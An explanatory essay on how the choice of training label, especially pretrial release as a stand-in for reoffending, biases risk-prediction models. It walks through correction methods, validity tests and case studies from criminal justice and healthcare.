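In words, among people who are alike on *X*, a higher *Z* goes with more of the proxy but less of the construct, or the other way round. Adding *Z* spreads out the predictions for people who previously had the same score. If it moves them in the wrong direction, it can only add error. (The proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with *Z*. A more general version requires that the new predictions have no positive correlation with the construct among people with the same *X*.)

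The paper's example is neighbourhood. Suppose Reed and another man both have three earlier arrests, but Reed lives where the police make more arrests for the same behaviour. Reed has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to be arrested three times there. If people's behaviour is fairly stable, he is also less likely to offend in future. But he may still be more likely to be rearrested, since the police will go on watching his neighbourhood closely. A model that adds neighbourhood to earlier arrests will correctly raise his predicted chance of rearrest, but anyone who reads that as his chance of reoffending will be misled.

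Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with variables that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the links from policing to arrests, from behaviour to arrests, and from earlier to later behaviour at 0.4 each. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with equal arrest records, its covariance is +0.31 with later arrests and −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.064 with later behaviour. The signs are opposite, so the developer should drop neighbourhood.

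Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary to justify dropping a feature. In this example, the signs stop being opposite once the link from neighbourhood to behaviour exceeds about 0.09, but the paper's formulas imply that the model without neighbourhood has the smaller squared error until that link reaches about 0.38.

The partly simulated study uses 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both models learned from real rearrests, using age and the number of earlier arrests, and one also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. True offending wasn't recorded, so the researchers simulated it with a formula in which a number, ρ, sets the effect of the district. Under that formula, a 30-year-old with one earlier arrest has a 31% chance of reoffending if he was arrested outside a heavily policed district. When ρ is −0.5, the same man arrested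 inside one has a 21% chance.

The model without the district predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the fuller model predicted it better when ρ was sufficiently positive. A court therefore cannot decide from this study whether to use location, because the answer depends on ρ, which is not in the arrest data. A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the proxy, but needs surveys, other research or judgement to estimate how it relates to the construct. If the label's only error is independent random noise, the usual advice to use more information is right.

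Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, object that this result gives developers no practical way to choose which features to drop. They propose keeping only features that experts have defined as relevant to the construct. They tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, after altering the real admission scores to favour men. When a standard method converted the application documents into numbers, applicants' gender could be predicted from those numbers almost perfectly, even without a gender column, so a model trained on them learned the bias. Models that used expert criteria, such as coursework and work experience, selected stronger groups of students with smaller gender disparities.

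*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that even the maximum label bias made no significant difference to equal opportunity in the COMPAS data, where the features only weakly predict group membership. This gives little reassurance to a developer using a release label, because features such as address and employment may predict wealth much more strongly.

### Modelling how the label arises

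A measurement model keeps the informative features and tries to describe the error in the label. It treats the intended outcome as an unobserved quantity and specifies how the features relate to that outcome and how the outcome produces the label. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) develops Bayesian versions, in which the researcher states beforehand how plausible different values of each unknown are. These statements, called priors, matter most where the data cannot determine a value.

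The first test uses the neighbourhood example. The data show only the total link between neighbourhood and arrests, say 0.4. All of it might come from policing, or 0.32 might come from policing and 0.08 from differences in behaviour (a link of 0.2 from neighbourhood to behaviour, times 0.4 from behaviour to arrest). Both explanations fit the arrest records equally well, so researchers need information from other sources about how neighbourhood affects behaviour and how behaviour affects arrests.

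When Mikhaeil and colleagues centred their priors on the true values, the measurement model predicted behaviour better than the models with and without neighbourhood. It did nearly as well as a model trained on the behaviour itself, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. But a real developer would not know the true values. When the researchers deliberately used a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, accuracy fell and the errors again differed between neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that good values may be unavailable for crime. A developer can still try a range of values and see whether the predictions change much.

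Their second test, on diabetes, is more realistic because outside estimates of underdiagnosis exist. The label was whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease, and blood tests in the same survey showed who had it. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with it. The researchers assumed that uninsured people needed more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and set each group's severity threshold to match these figures. If 14% of people in each group have diabetes, about 12% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have a diagnosis.

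The corrected model estimated risk well for both groups, whereas ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated it, especially for uninsured people if insurance was among the features. Accuracy in classifying individuals rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%. The main benefit was fairer risk estimates, which matter when a clinic offers tests to everybody above a certain risk level. The correction worked because somebody had measured how often diagnosis fails in each group, but reoffending has no equivalent of the blood test.

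### Combining several labels

If no single label is reliable, a researcher can combine several with different faults. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, treat the true outcome as the shared cause of several proxies and estimate it from what they have in common. The method assumes that the proxies' errors are unrelated, so that among people with the same true outcome, knowing one proxy gives no information about another.

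They tried this on the data from the study of healthcare spending as a stand-in for need. When a model predicted spending and adjusted for race, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score. A model that combined eight measures, including spending, blood pressure and chronic conditions, largely removed the difference. It also estimated that spending was 21.9% higher for white patients than for equally healthy Black patients. "Equally healthy" means equal on the model's estimate of health, so the figure depends on the eight measures and the assumption about their errors.

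That assumption would be hard to defend in criminal justice. A conviction usually requires an arrest, so an offence the police never discover is missing from both the rearrest and conviction labels. The method would treat the labels' agreement as a sign that both are accurate. Unpaid bail creates another shared error, because the resulting detention affects both convictions and rearrests.

Mhasawade and colleagues instead use the causal relations between labels to identify which ones are biased. They call a proxy that results from the construct unbiased if group membership affects it only through the construct. An arrest label is therefore biased with respect to poverty if a poor man is more likely to be arrested than a better-off man who does the same thing.

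Simulations with 10,000 people tested models trained on biased and unbiased proxies against the true outcome. A model trained on a biased proxy looked equally well calibrated for both groups when checked against that proxy. Checking it against an unbiased proxy revealed the difference in calibration, though less clearly when that proxy was noisy. A researcher therefore needs at least one label known to be unbiased, and can't identify that label from the data.

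In their test on the healthcare data, they took the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased measure of health. But Boeschoten and colleagues found that this number was among the measures that differed most between Black and white patients of equal estimated health. So at least one of the two analyses must rest on a doubtful assumption.

### What a release label would need

None of these studies applied its method to release or bail payments, but the earlier invented example of 1,000 poor and 1,000 better-off defendants shows what each method would require.

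The sensitivity analysis assumes that errors go in only one direction, because some reoffenders are missing from the records. A release label has errors in both directions. In the example, 182 poor defendants who would not reoffend stay in jail, and 102 who would reoffend go free. A researcher would have to assume the number of each kind of error for each group, and the range of possible results would probably be too wide to be useful.

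Leaving out features is easier. In the example, wealth is unrelated to reoffending but strongly related to release, so dropping wealth and signs of it, such as postcode, should bring the scores closer to true risk. The scores would still reflect judges' decisions rather than reoffending. If poorer defendants do reoffend somewhat more often, wealth is related to detention and reoffending in the same direction, so we cannot use the rule about opposite signs to decide whether to drop it.

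A measurement model is the best fit for a release label because we partly know how money distorts the label. The first step is to remove the effect of payment. In the example, 28% of poor defendants stay in jail and 70% of those given bail cannot pay it, so judges must have set bail for 0.28/0.7 = 40% of poor defendants. Among better-off defendants, 8% stay in jail and 20% of those given bail cannot pay it, which also gives 0.08/0.2 = 40%, so the apparent difference in risk between the groups disappears.

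For this step, a developer needs to know how the chance of payment varies with a defendant's means and the amount of bail. Estimating this requires records of bail amounts and of whether and when somebody paid, and some measure of what defendants and their relatives could raise. The amounts are essential because a defendant who could easily pay $500 might have no chance of paying $50,000. The calculation also relies on the release formula's doubtful assumption that payment is unrelated to risk among equally wealthy people. If the court file already shows who had bail set, the developer can count those people directly and doesn't need this calculation.

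The second step goes from judges' decisions to reoffending, and payment records can't help with it. Let *r* be the share of defendants who would reoffend. The judges in the example set bail for 70% of those who would reoffend and 32.5% of the others, so:

0.4 = 0.7*r* + 0.325(1 − *r*)

This gives the correct answer, *r* = 20%. But a developer who believed that the figures were 60% and 30% would get 33%. Better evidence on judges' accuracy would have to come from what defendants do when released, for example from comparisons of lenient and strict judges. (The Virginia study by Hochstedler Webb and colleagues attempted this second step without the first.)

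The most useful label to combine with release would be a confidential survey of offending, because its errors would not come from bail or the police. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the general point that measuring the outcomes of interest may require new data, and warns that collecting it in criminal justice carries social risks and raises ethical concerns. Self-reports have weaknesses, but a survey of even a few hundred defendants could help check a correction.

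### Fairness constraints on the biased label

Requiring equalized odds between poor and better-off defendants would not correct the bias in the release label, because a model that copies the label perfectly already satisfies that requirement.

Demographic parity does more to even out wrongful flags between the groups. Suppose a model must flag 180 people in each group of the example, and chooses those who stayed in jail first, at random among people with the same label. It flags 180 of the 280 poor defendants in jail, then all 80 better-off defendants in jail and 100 of those who went free. Among defendants who would not reoffend, it flags 15% of the poor and 17% of the better-off, compared with 23% and 6.5% if it flagged everyone who stayed in jail.

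The improvement depends on the assumption that both groups are equally risky, which is built into the example's figures. If the true rates differed, equal numbers of flags would create a new error. Isley and colleagues make a similar objection in admissions, where forcing parity can penalise qualified applicants from one group. Parity also does little to identify who would reoffend. The model catches only 63 of the 200 poor reoffenders and about 47 of the 200 better-off ones, because parity adds no information to the label.

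Correcting for bias in the label can also widen the gap in the intended outcome. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model of healthcare spending, spending became equal for Black and white patients with the same score at the programme's selection threshold, but the gap in their chronic conditions widened.

Fairness constraints sometimes help. Fogliato and colleagues compared four ways of flagging about 30% of defendants in the COMPAS data, two of which used fairness constraints. If α was above 0.08, the constrained models could have had equal error rates for reoffending, depending on who the hidden recidivists were, while the unconstrained models could not at any α up to 0.2. But this result concerns rearrest and race, and it allows for hidden offending only among white defendants. A developer who wants the same benefit with a release label would first have to show that the constraint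 offsets the error caused by money, and showing this requires the same outside evidence as correcting the label.

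## How to choose a training label

A developer can find most of the faults of a release label before training anything. It takes six steps:

1. Name the decision that the model will inform and the construct it should predict.
2. List the recorded outcomes that could serve as labels.
3. Draw how each of them arises.
4. Ask what affects each label besides the construct, and for whom.
5. Check a sample against a better measure.
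6. Write down the choice and who it may harm.

Coston and colleagues propose a similar series of questions for agencies considering a predictive tool. They prefer open questions to a checklist because a list of tasks to finish before launch presupposes that the agency will use the tool.

### The decision and the construct

The judge in Reed's case must decide whether to release him before trial. "Risk" is too vague to be the construct, since a man can be likely to miss court but unlikely to steal. To make it precise, Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The judge might ask whether Reed would commit a new offence before his case ends if he went home today. No judge would ask whether Reed will be released, because that is the judge's own decision.

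*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related thought experiment, the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what worries remain. If the label is rearrest, a court would still have to worry about crimes the police never discover. With a perfect forecast of release, the court would know which defendants judges would trust and which could pay bail, but not who would reoffend.

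### Drawing how a label arises

The candidates in a bail case include release, the judge's order, rearrest, conviction, a missed court date and self-reported offending. Few places record them all. For each one, the developer writes out the chain of events that leads to an entry in the data. Here are two of the chains:

- Release: charge and criminal record → judge's order → payment, if the order requires it → release.
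- Rearrest: release → new offence → police find out → arrest → booking.

The new offence is a link in the second chain and is missing from the first. (The second chain has shortcuts, since the police can arrest an innocent man.)

Guerdan and colleagues draw such chains as causal diagrams, in which arrows connect the recorded facts, the unrecorded facts, the decision, the outcome people care about and the proxy. They use the diagrams to separate five problems, which they group under the name target-variable bias:

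- Outcome measurement error: the proxy differs systematically from the intended outcome, as rearrest differs from reoffending.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome, as when two months in jail cost a man his job and he steals again.
- Selective labels: the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions.
- Selection bias: earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the outcome data contain too few of the others.
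- Confounding: something unrecorded, such as a relative in the courtroom, affects both the decision and the outcome.

Measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when people and a model guess the number of jellybeans in a jar. Bail decisions can involve all five.

The release label appears to avoid four of these problems, but only because it records the bail decision (plus a payment) rather than the defendant's later conduct. Every defendant has a release label, so no outcomes are missing, and nothing that happens after the decision can distort it. That may be part of its appeal, and a developer who judged labels by counting missing values would rate release above rearrest. But when release is used as a label for recidivism, the whole difference between the decision and the defendant's later conduct becomes measurement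 error.

Researchers often skip this step. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithmic advice, and 66 treated the recorded label as the outcome that mattered.

### Other causes, and whom they affect

Money is the main cause of release besides the judge's forecast, and it makes the label overstate the risk of poor defendants and understate the risk of better-off ones. The label also varies with the judge on duty, the local law and the day someone records it.

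Asking "for whom" requires a measure of wealth, which is hard to get. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats socioeconomic status as a construct and income as one imperfect proxy for it. Its example is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up the wages a claimant received in a rolling one-month period. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would lose benefits. A court that recorded income this way would misjudge which defendants could afford bail.

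### Seven tests of validity

Jacobs and Wallach also adopted seven tests from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot see. Together the tests assess construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same tests to language models as judges of generated text. The table applies them to release as a label for low risk of reoffending.

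| Test | What it asks | Release label |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a measure of the construct? | Only at a glance, since it comes before any new offence |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant part of the construct? | No, it includes nothing the defendant does after release |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Pretrial records cannot show this |
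| Discriminant validity | Is it distinct from measures of other things? | No, it also follows wealth |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events? | Detention predicts conviction, but partly by causing guilty pleas |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Poorly, since judges released defendants with very different records at the same rate |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Courts would hold more people who resemble those who couldn't pay |

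A researcher cannot check the convergent validity of release as a label by correlating it with, for example, rearrest before trial. Jailed defendants have no chance to be rearrested outside, so rearrest can be observed only among released defendants, who all have the same release label.

The earlier invented example of 2,000 defendants illustrates discriminant validity. Poor defendants stayed in jail 20 percentage points more often than better-off ones (28% against 8%), while people who would reoffend stayed in jail 17 points more often than people who would not (31.5% against 14.6%). The label therefore tracked poverty slightly more closely than it tracked reoffending.

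Jacobs and Wallach also ask about reliability, meaning whether repeating a measurement would give the same result. In Harris County, different magistrates agreed in only about 55% of similar cases, so a release label may depend largely on which magistrate was on duty.

### Medical spending and medical need

The best-known case of researchers checking a label against a better measure is the health-care study mentioned earlier, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial tool that hospitals used to choose patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. The tool used spending as a proxy for medical need.

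The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The tool did well at predicting cost, which was its label, but badly when checked against health. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year, and white patients $34,059. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

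Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get even for insured people, who may lack transport or time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute to the gap. Spending is therefore flawed as a label in much the same way as release, because it partly reflects what care people could get.

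"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" tested how much the label mattered by training three new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores in the model trained on total cost, and 26.7% in the model trained on active chronic conditions. The loss of accuracy was modest, since the top 3% in the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% in the cost model.

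The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise. The researchers started with the patients the commercial tool had selected and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This requires every patient's actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the figure measures the problem but is not a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

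Doctors did not correct the error, although they saw other information alongside the scores and made many of the enrolment decisions themselves. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with equal scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients predicted to have the most health conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. This is a reason to doubt that judges would notice and correct a bad label.

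The hospital had a better label available because it had measured illness separately from spending. Patients generally want their doctor to find out what is wrong with them, and the hospital tested people whether or not they were in the programme. The programme also had no large effect on that year's test results, so the results could be used to check the scores. None of these conditions holds for crime. Offenders try to avoid being caught, the main records come from police who look harder in some places than in others, and jailing people before trial makes it impossible to observe what they would have done if released.

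A small check can be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to tell which of three health labels was the least biased. With a release label, a developer could start by checking the files of 200 defendants listed as detained and counting how many had money bail set. This would measure how often money was a factor in their detention. Estimating reoffending would take a confidential survey or a statistical correction.

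### Testing a model against a forbidden outcome

Sometimes the developer has no better measure but does have a suspicion, for example that a risk score mostly picks out young people. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns such a suspicion into a statistical test. The developer names a permitted outcome, such as rearrest, and a forbidden one, such as being under 25. (Age may still be an input. The question is whether the score contains anything more.)

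The test converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for this purpose. It then compares the errors in the two probabilities for each person. The model passes if its errors are larger for the forbidden outcome than for the other by more than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied this test to the COMPAS scores, with rearrest within two years as the permitted outcome, and the scores failed for both age and race. For age, the p-value was about 1, so there was no evidence that the score predicted rearrest better than youth. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025. That threshold was half the usual 0.05 because there were two tests, so the score would have passed if Coston had tested race alone.

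The age result is weaker evidence than it looks. About 21% of the people in the file were under 25, and about 45% had a rearrest. Suppose the score were nothing but random numbers. The conversion would then give everybody a 21% chance of being young and a 45% chance of rearrest, with these average squared errors:

Age: 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.17

Rearrest: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25

So random numbers would also seem to predict age better than they predict rearrest, and would fail just as badly. Coston presents the conversion as protection against differences in how common the outcomes are. It corrects probabilities that are too high or too low overall, but a rare outcome still produces smaller errors than a common one. The race result doesn't have this problem, because 51% of the people in the file are Black, which is close to the rearrest rate.

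The AUC gives a better reason for concern because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The score identified young people almost as well as it identified people whom the police would arrest again. Some of that is expected, since younger people are rearrested more often.

The release label shows that the same weakness can also work the other way. In the invented example, staying in jail predicts poverty with an AUC of 0.60 and reoffending with an AUC of 0.58, so the test should flag the label. But the label passes because half of the defendants are poor and only a fifth would reoffend, which makes the average squared error higher for poverty (0.23) than for reoffending (0.16). A developer who uses the test should therefore check the AUCs too.

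Even a valid pass on this test would be limited evidence. Coston notes that a model can predict rearrest better than age or race while rearrest remains a poor measure of crime, and that the test leaves out people who were in jail and had no chance to reoffend. The test also relies on the developer to choose a sensible permitted outcome. If that outcome is release, a model that has learned who can afford bail may pass easily.

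### A recidivism label in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give a good example of a carefully built label. The label for RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009, marks whether somebody goes back to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Singh and Castillo prefer this label to rearrest because a court has examined the evidence and because arrest rates often differ between groups.

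Recidivism is hard to label because courts are slow. A man may finish one sentence and return to prison for a crime he committed before that sentence began, which is not recidivism. Staff had been working through such cases by hand, and the data were often out of date. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked random samples of its output and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until the labels matched. They then compared its output with existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015.

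The result covers 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. Among people released in 2019, the existing tool missed 84% of those who returned to prison, while the approach that Singh and Castillo recommend missed 31%. Their approach also wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out, compared with 5% for the existing tool.

The checks show that the program follows the official rule, but not that the rule captures reoffending. The rule misses undetected crimes and crimes that end in a fine. According to its published outline, the program also counts cases of "preventive sentencing", using the date of detention. If that term means custody before trial, the label partly records a court's decision to detain somebody, which a careful label should avoid.

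The training data also overrepresent recidivists. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo kept only the people who had already returned to prison, because the five-year follow-up had not ended for the others. As a result, about 55% of their training cases are recidivists, compared with 29% of the people released in 2019. Barenstein found much the same imbalance in the COMPAS file, but Singh and Castillo describe theirs openly and report that leaving out the 2015 to 2018 recidivists made the predictions less accurate.

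### Writing down the choice

The last step is meant to produce that openness. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) give another example in *WCLD*, a dataset of 1.5 million Wisconsin court cases published with a long account of how they made it. Their label is a new offence within two years of judgment. People in prison for most of that time could hardly reoffend, so the researchers treat the outcome as missing if the sentence was longer than 180 days. They say there is no agreed way to handle this, and they supply a second version of the label with a different rule. For violent crimes, they used the language model GPT-4 to sort about 45,000 charge descriptions, and they report that it sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

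The documentation also keeps readers from mistaking the "not_detained" column for a release label. According to Ash and colleagues, its positive value covers people who were released, put on probation or sentenced.

A developer who had to document a release label honestly would probably choose another label. The entry might read: "This label records whether the defendant left jail before trial, which depends on the judge's order and on whether anyone paid bail. It does not record offending. Poor defendants are more likely to appear high-risk than better-off defendants with the same conduct. The label is suitable for forecasting jail populations but not for deciding who should be in jail."

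The record should also cover uses that the developer did not intend. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prison staff lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and explained why, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose his release.

### Whether to predict at all

A researcher may go through all six steps and find no label that is good enough. Some people think this is already clear for detention before trial, which jails people whom no court has convicted because of a forecast. Every available label misses many offences or depends on police, courts or money. Courts most need to know about the people they would detain, but nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. On this view, a score may be interesting, but it cannot justify locking anybody up. Coston and colleagues connect their questions to a tradition of activists arguing for refusing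 some technologies outright, and to a continuing debate about when to repair an algorithm and when to abolish it.

The usual reply to proposals to abolish the model is that the law would still require judges to make a forecast, and they would base it on an address, a criminal record or a manner of speaking. These are also proxies, but nobody has written them down or can test them. Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches, and Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

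This is a strong argument against relying on judges' intuition alone, but a weaker one for detention. The American comparison evaluates judges by missed court dates and new arrests, so someone who rejects those labels need not accept its results. And if a judge's forecast is even less reliable than a model's, that suggests neither is a good reason to jail a person. The two sides mainly disagree about what a court should do when every forecast is poor. Singh and Castillo appeal to the principle of deciding for the defendant when in doubt, and propose giving each prisoner the lowest score produced by any of a set of similarly accurate models. They accept that this will miss some people who reoffend.

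The reply doesn't justify using release as the label. A model trained on release learns from the same judges' forecasts, including their unstated proxies, and release also depends on whether the defendant can afford bail.

The choice of label also depends on what the court does with the prediction. A record of missed court dates is a poor basis for jailing someone as a flight risk, but a reasonable one for deciding who gets a text message the day before a hearing, where a wrong prediction leads to one unnecessary text.
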